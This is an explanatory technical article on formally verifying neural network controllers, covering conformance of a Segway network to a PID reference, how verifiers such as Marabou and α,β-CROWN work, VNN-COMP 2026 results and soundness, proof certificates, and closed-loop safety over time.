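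The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The predicate p may allow several outputs for the same input, and the condition requires the network to be within ε of all of them. Suppose a reference controller may send any value from 0 to 1. A network that always sends 0.5 refines this specification without any tolerance, but it fails the condition unless ε is at least 0.5. This problem does not arise for a reference like AnglePID, which allows exactly one output per input.

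Attala and colleagues' contract for AnglePID is also weaker than it looks, because it requires the controller to accept at least one value of anewError, rather than every value. A component that accepted only the reading 0.2 would satisfy this part of the contract. The network accepts every value, so its proof is sound, but an engineer who reuses the pattern should strengthen the wording.

### The Segway query

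Attala and colleagues check the inequality with a verifier called Marabou. They compare the network's output with fixed numbers rather than with AnglePID's formula, so they have to divide the inputs into small regions.

Both inputs run from 0 to 1 after scaling, and each range is split into 100 intervals of width w = 0.01. One interval for the error and one for the difference form a box, with a₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ b₁ and a₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ b₂. If P and D are not negative, AnglePID's lowest output in the box is L = P × a₁ + D × a₂, and its highest is U = P × b₁ + D × b₂. The 2025 query for the box is then:

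*Is there an input in the box for which F(x₁, x₂) ≥ L + ε + δ or F(x₁, x₂) ≤ U − ε − δ?*

The tolerance ε is 0.085, and δ is 0.000001. Attala and colleagues add δ because Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. The opposite of "at most ε" is "more than ε", which they replace with "at least ε + δ".

The 2025 paper does not state P and D. If AnglePID's output is scaled so that it also runs from 0 to 1, then P + D = 1, because two inputs of 1 must produce the output 1. As an illustration, let P = 0.9 and D = 0.1, which are close to the trained network's own coefficients of 0.915 and 0.099. Consider the box with an error from 0.50 to 0.51 and a difference from 0.20 to 0.21:

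- AnglePID's output runs from L = 0.47 to U = 0.48.
- The query looks for a network output of at least 0.555001 or at most 0.394999.
- With the weights in the thesis, the network's output runs from about 0.463 to 0.473.

No counterexample exists, so the box passes.

If a box passes the query, the error is bounded at every point in it. Let f be AnglePID's output at some point in the box, so that L ≤ f ≤ U. The query found nothing, so F < L + ε + δ, which gives F − f < ε + δ. Likewise, F > U − ε − δ, which gives f − F < ε + δ. The query as printed therefore proves that the error is below ε + δ, or 0.085001, which is slightly more than the ε in the theorem. The difference is harmless here, and leaving δ out of the query would remove it.

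Even a perfect copy of AnglePID can fail. Its output reaches U at the top corner of the box, and to pass it must stay below L + ε + δ. It therefore passes only if

ε + δ > U − L = (P + D) × w.

If we ignore the tiny δ, the tolerance must exceed (P + D) times the interval width, which is 0.01 when P + D = 1. The reported tolerance of 0.085 is well above this minimum.

The 2023 paper uses the opposite corners of the box. The corresponding statement in Attala's thesis uses the lower corner twice, but its proof ends with the same corners as the 2023 paper. The choice of corners affects what it means for a network to pass. The numbers below are for P + D = 1, w = 0.01 and ε = 0.085.

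| Version | Where the network's output must lie | Bound on the error after a pass | Tolerance that a perfect copy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 paper | Between L − ε and U + ε | ε + (P + D) × w = 0.095 | Any above 0 |
| Thesis, as stated | Between L − ε and L + ε | ε + (P + D) × w = 0.095 | Above (P + D) × w = 0.01 |
| 2025 paper | Between U − ε − δ and L + ε + δ | ε + δ = 0.085001 | Above (P + D) × w − δ = 0.009999 |

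The 2023 query accepts some networks that do not conform with tolerance ε. The 2025 query corrects this almost completely, but it can reject networks that do conform.

These limits also explain why the 2025 theorem requires the reference to be a monotonic function. The lower and upper corners of a box give the lowest and highest outputs only if the output never falls when an input rises. A controller that clips its output at a maximum still meets this condition, but the reference x₁ − x₂ does not. In a box where both inputs run from 0.50 to 0.51, its value is 0 at both the lower and upper corners but ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 across the box, so the query would miss this variation. If a function falls steadily with one input, an engineer can choose different corners. If the output rises and then falls within a box, no choice of corners is safe in general.

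### How many boxes were checked?

The proof must cover every combination of an error interval and a difference interval, which makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 boxes. The 2023 paper counts the conditions this way, but the 2025 paper describes one query per interval, and its Segway formula uses the same index for the inputs and the intervals. The 2025 paper does not state how many queries the researchers ran.

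If there were only 100 queries, with both inputs in the same interval each time, they covered only a strip along the diagonal of the input square, about 1% of its area. They could then miss serious errors. Suppose training had swapped the two coefficients, so that the network computed 0.1 × x₁ + 0.9 × x₂. This network would pass all 100 queries, because the inputs are nearly equal along the diagonal. But with an error of 1 and a difference of 0, it would output 0.1 where AnglePID outputs 0.9.

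RoboStar's web page for the Segway case study refers to a repository of verification files, which may show the number of queries. For this network, a short calculation can also replace the queries. The network is linear over almost the whole square, so its error is largest at a corner. With the illustrative constants, the network's largest error is about 0.015 and occurs when the error input is 0 and the difference is 1.

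The number of boxes matters more when the tolerance is finer or the network has more inputs. Reducing the minimum tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 1,000 intervals per input and a million boxes. Attala mentions that one network with five inputs could replace all three of the Segway's correction components. At 100 intervals per input, that network would require ten billion boxes.

Comparing a network with a linear reference does not require boxes. An engineer can add a final node that subtracts P × x₁ + D × x₂ from the network's output, then use the verifier to check whether the result can leave the range from −ε to ε anywhere in the square. The scaled inputs are never negative, so additional ReLU nodes can carry them unchanged to the last layer. This comparison has no minimum tolerance and needs no monotonicity. In *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network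 Controllers*, Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar use a similar idea to compare two neural controllers for the same physical system, by combining both networks into one and analysing its possible outputs.

The tolerance ε is in scaled units whichever query an engineer uses. An ε of 0.085 is 8.5% of the output range, so if the range spans 200 units of motor speed, the network's command may differ from the conventional controller's by up to 17 units. Attala and colleagues say that the system's requirements should determine ε, but they do not derive 0.085 from a Segway's requirements.

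### Tolerances add up

Attala notes that conformance is not transitive: if A conforms to B and B conforms to C, it does not follow that A conforms to C with the same ε. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that, for every input x, A's output is within ε₁ of B's, and B's is within ε₂ of C's. Then

|A(x) − C(x)| ≤ |A(x) − B(x)| + |B(x) − C(x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

A therefore conforms to C within the sum of the two tolerances. The rule that exact rearrangement loses no accuracy is the special case in which one tolerance is zero.

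The sum is useful in practice. If a proof showed that the program on the robot stays within 0.000001 of the network's contract, the limit observed in Attala's tests, the program would conform to AnglePID with a tolerance of 0.085002, including δ. Retraining can add much more to the tolerance. If a new version of the network stays within 0.02 of the old one, it conforms to AnglePID with a tolerance of 0.105, and no one has to repeat the original proof. After ten such updates, the guaranteed tolerance would be 0.285. The latest network might still be very close to AnglePID, but only a direct comparison could show that.

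The addition rule suggests that networks can be compared with each other if one keeps track of the total tolerance, although Attala concludes that the lack of transitivity prevents such comparisons. Conformance is also not antisymmetric, so two components can conform to each other without being equal. For example, two networks whose outputs always differ by 0.05 conform to each other with a tolerance of 0.085.

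### Back to the whole software

In the thesis, Attala also writes that conformance is "not compositional, in general". The 2025 paper relies on "the compositionality of conformance" to extend a result about one cycle to a controller that runs forever, but the two statements are about different ways of combining components.

The 2025 argument is that errors do not accumulate over repeated cycles. Both controllers are memoryless, so an error in one cycle does not enter the next calculation. Given the same sequence of inputs, the network's output stays within ε of AnglePID's however many cycles have run. This would change if another component stored the network's output and sent it back as an input. For example, if the controller added a small correction to its own previous output each time, every cycle could contribute a new error of up to 0.085. After one second, or 200 cycles, the bound would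 reach 17 on an output range only 1 wide. The tolerance therefore still holds with external memory only if that memory does not depend on the network's earlier outputs.

The thesis is about combining the network with other components. A component that multiplies the network's output by ten also multiplies the error by ten. A component that stops the motors when the output exceeds 0.5 could turn a tiny numerical difference, such as 0.499 versus 0.501, into a different event. Conformance of the network alone does not account for these effects.

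Neither problem arises with the Segway. BalanceSTM adds the angle correction to the speed correction, then adds or subtracts the rotation correction, depending on the motor. Whether it stops the motors depends on the measured angle, not on the network's output. Each motor command therefore differs from the original by at most ε, given the same sensor readings and the same other corrections. This bound does not establish how the differences affect the vehicle's motion.

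Attala and colleagues use conformance to transfer a property from the original software to the version with the network. They proved in Isabelle that the original software sets both motors to P times the measured angle if the angle is within its limits, P is not zero and the other constants of the three correction components are zero. They conclude that the version with the network does the same, within a tolerance.

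The condition that the other constants are zero needs care because it includes D. An engineer can set D to zero in AnglePID, but the trained network will still respond to the difference. With the weights in the thesis, the network's output changes by about 0.099 as the difference goes from one end of its range to the other. AnglePID's output with D = 0 does not change, so the two outputs must differ by at least 0.049 somewhere. The property therefore carries over only with a tolerance proved for D = 0, and a proof for the D that the network learned from does not provide that tolerance.

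In 2023 the theory also lacked a general hiding operator, which affects this last step. RoboChart hides the events anewError, adiff and angleOutputE in the model of the whole because they connect two parts of the software, leaving only sensor and motor events. The only hiding operator available was Attala's, which works only for contracts with the network's form, which BalanceSTM and the network together do not have. The conformance proof for the network is complete without a general operator, but a proof about the motors that stays inside the theory of contracts would need one.

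### An operating range as a precondition

Marabou's result covers only inputs between 0 and 1, so the tolerance does not apply to sensor readings outside that range. The York theorems give the values a type that excludes such readings, which amounts to assuming they never occur.

The precondition can state this limit openly. For the Segway it could be:

*The trace contains no anewError or adiff event whose scaled value is below 0 or above 1.*

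A precondition that inputs stay in range meets the theory's rule for preconditions, because no later event can undo an out-of-range input. Suppose AnglePID's contract, with its loosened outputs, has this precondition. The first refinement obligation still holds, since the network's own precondition is true. The other two obligations now concern only traces whose inputs are in range, and the inequality they require for these traces is the one that a complete set of Marabou queries proves.

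Under the new precondition, the contract guarantees nothing for an input outside the range, not even that the network will produce an output. BalanceSTM currently sends the angle to the network first and compares it with the limit maxAngle only when it decides whether to stop the motors. It would instead have to check the angle before sending it, and it would need a similar check for the gyroscope reading. Another option is to leave the precondition as `true` and move the range into the guarantee. The contract would then guarantee that the network always produces an output, and that this output is within ε of AnglePID's if the inputs were in range. This version still guarantees that the network will not block the rest of the software.

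Daggitt (2026) gives a contract with an explicit range for a network that keeps a vehicle on a road. Written as a design, it is

|x| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |y| ≤ 3.25 ⊢ |out' − (y − 2x)| < 1.25.

Daggitt's contract has the same form as conformance to a linear reference controller, with an operating range of −3.25 to 3.25 and a tolerance of 1.25. Daggitt chose it because it is strong enough to prove that the vehicle stays on the road, not because an existing controller used the same formula.

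The York group has also worked on assumptions for robot software more generally. Fang Yan presented the paper "Automated Verification of Robot Software Models with Assume-Guarantee Reasoning in Isabelle/HOL" in July 2026 (RoboStar, 2026). Assume-guarantee reasoning proves each component correct under assumptions that the other components must meet, which is the kind of argument an operating range requires.

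### Should a network only imitate?

A network that stays close to AnglePID cannot be much better than AnglePID. It also needs three multiplications instead of two. The Segway example demonstrates the method but gives no practical reason to use a network.

In their 2024 talk, Attala and colleagues list learning from experience as one of the advantages of neural networks. A network that learns this way should sometimes act differently from the controller it replaces. A small ε would rule out improvements as well as mistakes, and a large ε would allow both.

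The objection is weaker when the existing controller makes good decisions but needs too much time or storage. If the aim is to make the same decisions with fewer resources, conformance is the right requirement. Attala's thesis mentions an aircraft collision avoidance system that originally used a large look-up table. A network gave comparable, slightly more accurate results, ran faster, and used a thousandth of the storage. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe growing interest in using networks to replace controllers that depend on handcrafted rules or difficult optimisation.

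A reference controller can also leave room for improvement by allowing a range of outputs. For example, it could require a correction between 80% and 120% of AnglePID's. The definition of conformance already permits this, since a network that refines a specification may choose among the outputs it allows. The York theorems would need a change, because their condition demands closeness to every allowed output. If the lowest and highest allowed outputs are l(x) and u(x), the condition for a single output becomes

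l(x) − ε ≤ F(x) ≤ u(x) + ε.

A verifier can check this as easily as the original inequality. Justifying the 80% and the 120% is harder, because AnglePID's formula gives only one output for each input and doesn't show how far a better controller could safely depart from it.

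## How do neural network verifiers work, and can they be trusted?

The proof that the Segway network conforms to AnglePID relies on answers from the verifier Marabou. One wrong answer would leave part of the proof unsupported. The contract's value therefore depends on how Marabou and similar programs reach their answers and how often those answers are wrong.

### The question a verifier answers

A verifier receives a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden region of outputs. It searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the given region whose output is forbidden. The result is "sat" (satisfiable) if the verifier finds one and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) if it proves that none exists. The terms refer to whether any input satisfies the description of a counterexample. The verifier may also run out of time and return "unknown".

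This query is the refinement rule for designs turned around. A network that computes F refines P ⊢ Q if every x that satisfies P gives an output that satisfies Q, so the verifier looks for an x with

P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x, F(x)).

For the one-neuron network y = ReLU(2x + 0.05) and a tolerance of 0.1, the verifier searches for an x between 0 and 1 at which y − 2x is above 0.1 or below −0.1. This query concerns a single evaluation of the network, so it contains no events, traces or refusals. Verifying a reactive contract therefore also requires the York theorems about communication.

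### Splitting into linear cases

A ReLU node is active if its total is positive and inactive if its total is negative. Once we fix which nodes are active, the network becomes a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can then check whether any input in that case breaks the property. The Segway network has two ReLU nodes, so there are at most four cases to check, but a network with 300 ReLU nodes can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

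In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends a linear programming algorithm to ReLU nodes and splits a node into its two cases only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 nodes each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Marabou followed in 2019, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as combining logical search, linear programming and case splitting. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so the worst-case running time is probably still exponential, whatever splitting strategy is used.

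The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows what a split achieves. It computes the absolute value of x, so its output never exceeds 1 for inputs from −1 to 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method works out a range for each node. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This isn't enough to prove the property. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the separate ranges do not record that both nodes depend on the same x. Splitting on the first node restores the connection:

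- If the node is active, x is between 0 and 1. Then −x is at most 0, the second node outputs 0, and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If the node is inactive, x is between −1 and 0. The first node outputs 0, and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

### Bounding with straight lines

Many current verifiers first try bounds that keep track of the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the method behind α,β-CROWN, one of these verifiers. Suppose that a node's total s lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, so that the node may be active or inactive. Its output then lies between two straight lines:

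αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − ℓ) / (u − ℓ),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. A node whose total cannot change sign needs no approximation.

The verifier works backwards from the network's output to find an upper bound on it. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if negative. It then substitutes the formula for the node's total, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear expression, so its largest value over a box of inputs is at one of the corners.

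In the absolute-value network, ℓ is −1 and u is 1 for both nodes. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. This method proves that y is at most 1 without the split that the plain ranges needed.

Linear bounds are not always this accurate. Take z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) on the same inputs. Its largest value is 0.5, at x = 0.5, and the linear bound is

z ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1).

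The right side reaches 1 when α = 0 and 3 when α = 1. The best choice, α = 1/4, gives a maximum of 0.75. α,β-CROWN finds good values of α with the same kind of gradient calculation that trains networks. But no value of α proves that z is at most 0.6.

Splitting the inputs at 0 solves the problem. For negative x, both nodes are inactive and z is 0. For positive x, the first node outputs x exactly, and α = 1/2 gives the bound x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5.

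In branch and bound, the verifier calculates a bound for a region, splits the region if the bound is too loose, and repeats this on the pieces. It can split either an input's range or a node's two cases. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to its technique for including node splits in the bounds. To choose which input to split, the verifier can multiply the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and split the input with the largest product. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. Before attempting a proof, the verifier searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient.

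NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, calculates the set of possible outputs layer by layer. *NNV* (2020) describes an exact method and a faster method that calculates a larger set containing the true one. NNV can also analyse a network together with the robot it controls.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on the same queries, using cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries about 467 networks, and an extended track added six benchmarks with 245 queries. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

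Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, so the highest possible total in the main track was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
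| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the maximum of 600 points. Marabou did not take part. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second in both tracks, wrote it in two months with an AI programming tool, Claude Code.

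The last column counts false proofs and faulty counterexamples together. Agate's developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. An engineer can detect a faulty counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is more dangerous because it may lead the engineer to put a bad controller on a robot.

### Control networks and image networks

The benchmarks include several control problems with few inputs and image classifiers with thousands. The table compares some of them. For each benchmark, the last two columns give the shares of queries that α,β-CROWN and the third-best tool on that benchmark solved.

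| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | α,β-CROWN | Third-best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| cersyve (safety of control systems) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 203,000 | 100% | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a quadrotor) | 6 | 275 | 100% | 11% |
| CIFAR100 (images) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 80% | 69% |
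| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 89% | 70% |
| VGGNet16 (images) | about 150,000 | 138 million | 100% | 83% |

When researchers first tried the ACAS Xu queries, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

LinearizeNN is the closest of these benchmarks to the York group's problem. It tests whether a network's output stays within a margin of a linear formula, which conformance to AnglePID also requires. Its proposers added connections that carry the inputs to the last layer so that the verifier could compare them with the output. The network has about 200,000 parameters, compared with five in the Segway's, yet nine tools solved all 60 queries. However, each query covers only the region where one linear formula applies, so a contract for a wide operating range could need many queries.

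The difficulty of a query depends more on how much of the input space it covers, and how many nodes can be either active or inactive there, than on the number of parameters in the network. LSNC-ReLU has the smallest network in the table, but only two tools solved all 80 queries and the next best solved nine. VGGNet16 has half a million times as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its queries, some of which allow only a single pixel to change.

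Splitting input ranges into smaller pieces works best for controllers with few inputs. A verifier can do this for two or five inputs, but halving each range once for an image with 3,072 inputs would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Image queries therefore use narrow ranges. In one benchmark, each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range, so a proof covers only slight variations on one picture. A contract for a controller that steers by camera would have to cover every picture the camera might take.

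The proposers of CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet removed queries that basic linear bounds could settle, so the image percentages are not typical success rates. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran a broader test of α,β-CROWN on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 5% of 60,000 queries timed out. For one type of classifier, a wider network raised the timeout rate from 6.6% to 14.3%.

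Current verifiers should therefore be able to handle a fully connected controller with thousands of parameters and a handful of sensor inputs, although success is not certain. An engineer will probably have to try more than one tool and may have to simplify the property.

### Looking for false proofs

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. Competitions are a limited test of soundness because nobody knows most of the answers in advance. The VNN-COMP organisers accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof passes if its counterexample is hard to find.

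The results on ViT, a benchmark of small image transformers, may include undetected errors. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's developers may have found a better method for transformers, but on CIFAR100 ACT proved only 35 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127, and it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. No tool found a counterexample on ViT, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed most queries for which a search could find one, and they warn that the remaining queries may not expose an unsound verifier. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, scored 61.5 points on ViT to ACT's 100, and this gap accounts for most of the points it missed overall.

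SoundnessBench addresses this problem by building some of its 60 queries around counterexamples that are known in advance but that ordinary searches rarely find. Five tools, among them α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and CORA, proved 14 properties each. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples and gave one incorrect result. Vibecheck found 39 and gave no incorrect results. CORA found none and left the other 46 queries open, as a sound verifier should when it cannot decide. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results.

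Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of networks built from 100 logic puzzles with known answers. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that the organisers use as a baseline, gave 14 incorrect results on this benchmark.

Some tools use methods that can't give certain results. SobolBox samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs, and its developer states that its "unsat" results are unsound. For large networks, NNV can fall back on a statistical method with probabilistic guarantees. Readers of a verification report need to know which method produced each result.

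Researchers can also prove that part of a verifier is correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for VERAPAK, which repeatedly cuts an input box into smaller ones and passes them to other tools. They modelled the cutting procedure in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof support, and proved that it ends, that the smaller boxes cover the original exactly, and that they overlap at most along their edges.

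With real numbers, the splitting could go on forever. Davis and colleagues' proof that it ends therefore relies on the smallest gap between 32-bit floating-point numbers, 2⁻¹⁴⁹, which limits a range of width 1 to at most 149 halvings. Two inputs allow 298 successive splits, enough to create far more boxes than any computer could process, so the proof does not guarantee an answer in useful time. It also assumes that the tools that examine each box and the library function that sorts the box's dimensions are correct. The researchers tested the Python program on generated inputs but did not prove it correct.

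### Rounding and the network on the robot

Verifiers usually model a network's arithmetic with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. A node that adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 therefore gets 0 instead of 1, while adding the 1 last gives the right answer. Robots and graphics processors may add numbers in different orders and so get different results.

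Rounding can affect the verifier's own calculation as well as the network's. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites Jia and Rinard (2020), who exploited numerical errors to refute claims that a network was robust, and Szász and colleagues (2025), who argued that a verifier can be sound for the idealised network but unsound for the one in use.

The competition's organisers had to deal with the same issue in their rules. In 2026 they stopped allowing any tolerance on a counterexample's input. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. PyRAT's developers account for rounding in the calculations it makes on ordinary processors.

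A safety margin protects a proof against small rounding errors. With the illustrative constants used earlier, the Segway network's error is so far below the tolerance that the rounding differences Attala measured could hardly change the conclusion. For a network close to the limit, an engineer can use the verifier to prove a slightly stricter bound than the contract needs.

The verifier may also analyse a different network from the one on the robot. Engineers usually train a network in one program and export it to a file that the verifier can read. George and colleagues list mistakes that can occur in this process, such as swapped dimensions or differences in how image edges are handled or inputs are preprocessed. The file may still load and run normally despite such a mistake, even though the proof is about the wrong function.

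The Segway's software has such a weak point where it scales the inputs. If it used the wrong range to convert an angle, the proof about the network would still hold but would no longer apply to the vehicle.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it is harder to check a claim that none exists. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual solution, a proof tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. For each final case, the tree contains a list of numbers that can be used to show that its inequalities contradict each other.

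The absolute-value network has a short proof of this kind. Let the forbidden outputs be those with y ≥ 1.5, and split on the first node. If it is active, then y = x, and a counterexample would have to satisfy

- x ≤ 1,
- y − x ≤ 0,
- −y ≤ −1.5.

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. The certificate for this case is the list (1, 1, 1), which means each inequality is added once. In the inactive case, the inequalities are −x ≤ 1, y + x ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −1.5, and the same list gives the same contradiction.

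Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever a system of this kind has no solution. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the conditions a checker must test. No number in the list may be negative, and after each inequality is multiplied by its number, the left sides must add up to zero and the right sides to less than zero. The proof must also justify any bounds it derives from the ReLUs, for example that the second node outputs 0 when x is positive. *PICID* (2025) describes how a proof tree stores these steps as lemmas, each with its own evidence.

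A checker for such proofs is much simpler than a verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that proving a mature verifier correct would be "close to infeasible", because it is a large library that runs on several platforms. If a certificate passes a correct checker, the result holds for the network and property in the query, even if the verifier contains bugs and whether a person or an AI wrote it.

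*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) enabled Marabou to produce certificates. The first checker for these certificates was written in C++, so users had to trust that program too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) introduced a checker in Imandra, a proof assistant with exact arithmetic, and offered faster modes that check less. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) introduced Imarabou, whose central checking procedure has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The paper leaves open whether the whole implementation can be proved correct in this way.

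Certificates can take up a lot of memory, even for a small network, because the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of nodes. VNN-COMP did not require certificates in 2026, so none of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 "unsat" results had to come with one. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal.

### Networks inside proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Isabelle rely on a small core program, the kernel, to check proofs. In 2023 Brucker and Stell imported trained classifiers into Isabelle and proved properties of them. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) uses Isabelle to prove the universal approximation theorem, which states that networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem does not show whether a particular trained network approximates AnglePID.

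TorchLean, built by George and colleagues, defines networks in the proof assistant Lean. The same definition is used to train, run and verify a network, which removes one source of mismatches. Outside tools can propose bounds, which a program in Lean recalculates. George and colleagues tried this on 30 queries about handwritten digits. Plain ranges proved none of the properties, and linear bounds checked in Lean proved six. An outside version of the linear method proved 13, but without the check in Lean.

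Even the six results require some trust, because the Lean program recalculated the bounds with the computer's ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about. TorchLean also contains an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic that the kernel can reason about, but it is slow. In one experiment with a neural controller, a training step took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the exact model.

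In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) keep the network outside the proof assistant. An engineer writes the network's contract once in their language, Vehicle, which translates it into queries for Marabou and a statement for Rocq, Isabelle, Agda or Imandra. In Rocq, the network appears as an unknown function, and an axiom states that this function satisfies the contract. The proof assistant checks everything that follows from the axiom, but accepts the axiom itself because Marabou found no counterexample.

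The table shows how far each step from a contract to a working robot has been checked.

| Step | What researchers have checked | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| From the reactive contract to an inequality | The York group's conformance theorem | That the model describes the real software |
| From the inequality to the verifier's queries | The York theorem about the query formulas | The files sent to Marabou, or Vehicle's translation |
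| From the queries to "no counterexample" | Marabou's certificates, if Imarabou checks them | Marabou itself, if nobody checks a certificate |
| From the verifier's answer to a theorem | Lean recalculates the bounds in TorchLean | Ordinary floating-point arithmetic in TorchLean; the axiom in Vehicle |
| From the verified network to the exported one | Tests on sample inputs | That the two agree on all other inputs |
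| From real arithmetic to the robot's processor | TorchLean's proofs about rounding in basic operations | That the processor behaves like the model |

For a network as small as the Segway's, an engineer could leave out the verifier. Each of the four cases is a set of linear inequalities with decimal coefficients, which proof assistants can solve automatically with exact arithmetic. The kernel would then check the whole inequality between the network and AnglePID, so the engineer would not need Marabou or an axiom.

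## Does a contract on each control step keep the robot safe over time?

A contract on each control step does not by itself keep a robot safe over time. The Segway network's contract limits how far its output can be from AnglePID's when both receive the same inputs. If the two controllers ran on identical vehicles, their inputs would soon differ, because each command changes the vehicle's motion and therefore its next sensor readings. The contract doesn't determine whether an error shrinks or grows as it goes round this closed loop between controller and robot.

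### One tolerance, three robots

Take a robot with a single state variable x, such as its distance from a line it should follow. Suppose that under the reference controller x(k+1) = a·x(k), so each control cycle multiplies the distance by a fixed factor a. A network then replaces the controller, and its command differs from the reference command by at most ε. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a command error of ε move the robot by ε in one cycle. If a robot with the reference controller and a robot with the network start in the same place, the largest possible gap between them follows the rule

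e(k+1) = a·e(k) + ε, with e(0) = 0.

The first term is the old gap after the loop has multiplied it by a, and the second is the new error. With the Segway's tolerance of 0.085, the rule gives:

| Factor a | Gap after 10 cycles | Gap after 50 cycles | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.846 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 3.36 | 8.5 |
| 1.05 | 1.07 | 17.8 | None |

When a is below 1, the gap never exceeds ε/(1 − a). If each robot must stay within 1 unit of where the reference controller would have taken it, a tolerance of 0.085 is enough for the first robot, however long it runs. The second robot could break the limit in cycle 13 and the third in cycle 10. At the Segway's rate of one cycle every 5 milliseconds, both cycles fall within the first tenth of a second.

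The table shows the worst case, in which every error pushes the robot the same way. Some errors on a real robot would probably cancel out, but the contract allows the worst case. A factor above 1 means that the reference controller lets deviations grow, so copying it more closely only delays a large gap. With ε = 0.0085, the gap is still 1.78 after 50 cycles and rising.

The factor *a* depends on the robot's mass, motors and cycle time, none of which are in the network's contract. A proof of safety therefore requires a model of the robot's physics.

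### Following every possible motion

Reachability analysis calculates a region that contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time. It works through one control period after another:

1. Start with a set of possible initial states, such as a range for each position and speed.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set, using the same kinds of bounds as verifiers.
3. Use the physical model to bound the robot's motion during one control period, for every state in the set and every command within the bounds.
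4. Take the states at the end of the period as the new starting set, and repeat.

If none of the calculated sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the time covered. The third step has to include every moment of the period, because a robot can hit something between two sensor readings.

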